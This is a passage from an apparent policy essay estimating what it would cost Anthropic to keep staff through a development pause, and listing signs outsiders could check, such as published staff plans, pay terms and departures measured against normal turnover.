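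The company would pay the salaries anyway, so the extra cost is $2.55 billion. Whether the full package is worth that much depends on how many people would otherwise leave. If a walkout by opponents would cost $5 billion, as in the earlier examples, the package pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of a walkout by at least 51 percentage points. The bonuses alone need to lower it by only 15 points. A company that cared only about money would therefore probably pay the bonuses and let staff bear the loss on their shares.

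The compensation for shares is also the figure most likely to be too low. Anthropic's employees hold an average of about $44 million of equity each. If the 1,500 held that much, compensating them for a 30% fall in share value would cost almost $20 billion, nearly all of the company's revenue for the six months. A realistic scheme would need a cap, perhaps covering only each person's first $4 million. That would fully protect many recent hires but leave early employees with a large loss.

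### What outsiders could check

Companies could make most of these arrangements in private, but some would leave traces.

| What to look for | A good sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff plans | The company publishes which teams would stop and where their members would go | The plan may not suit the actual cause of the pause |
| Money set aside | Its safety policy or accounts commit funds to a pause | It may be free to spend them on something else |
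| Pay terms | Standard offer letters explain what happens to pay and shares in a pause | Star researchers may have negotiated separate terms |
| Staff consultation | An outside body runs an anonymous survey and publishes the results | Staff may not know how they would react to a long pause |
| Departures during a partial pause | Few of the people who had to stop work leave for rivals | Unvested shares may be keeping them there |

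Anthropic already publishes some safety goals with deadlines, a format that would also suit a staff plan. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company set a goal for testing its safeguards, due by January 2027, and completed it in October. Anthropic could also set a date for a pause rehearsal and report what went wrong.

Outsiders also need to know whether a pause is real before they can learn from how staff react to it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the November delay asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after announcing it so publicly would be flagrant enough that somebody would blow the whistle. That is plausible, but it depends on someone who knows about the deception being willing to risk reporting it.

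Departures are probably the best evidence, if outsiders compare them with normal turnover. A company with 1,500 staff that normally loses 10% a year would expect to lose about 75 people in six months. If 90 left during a six-month pause, the pause might have driven away only 15 of them. It would also matter how many of those 15 joined a rival.
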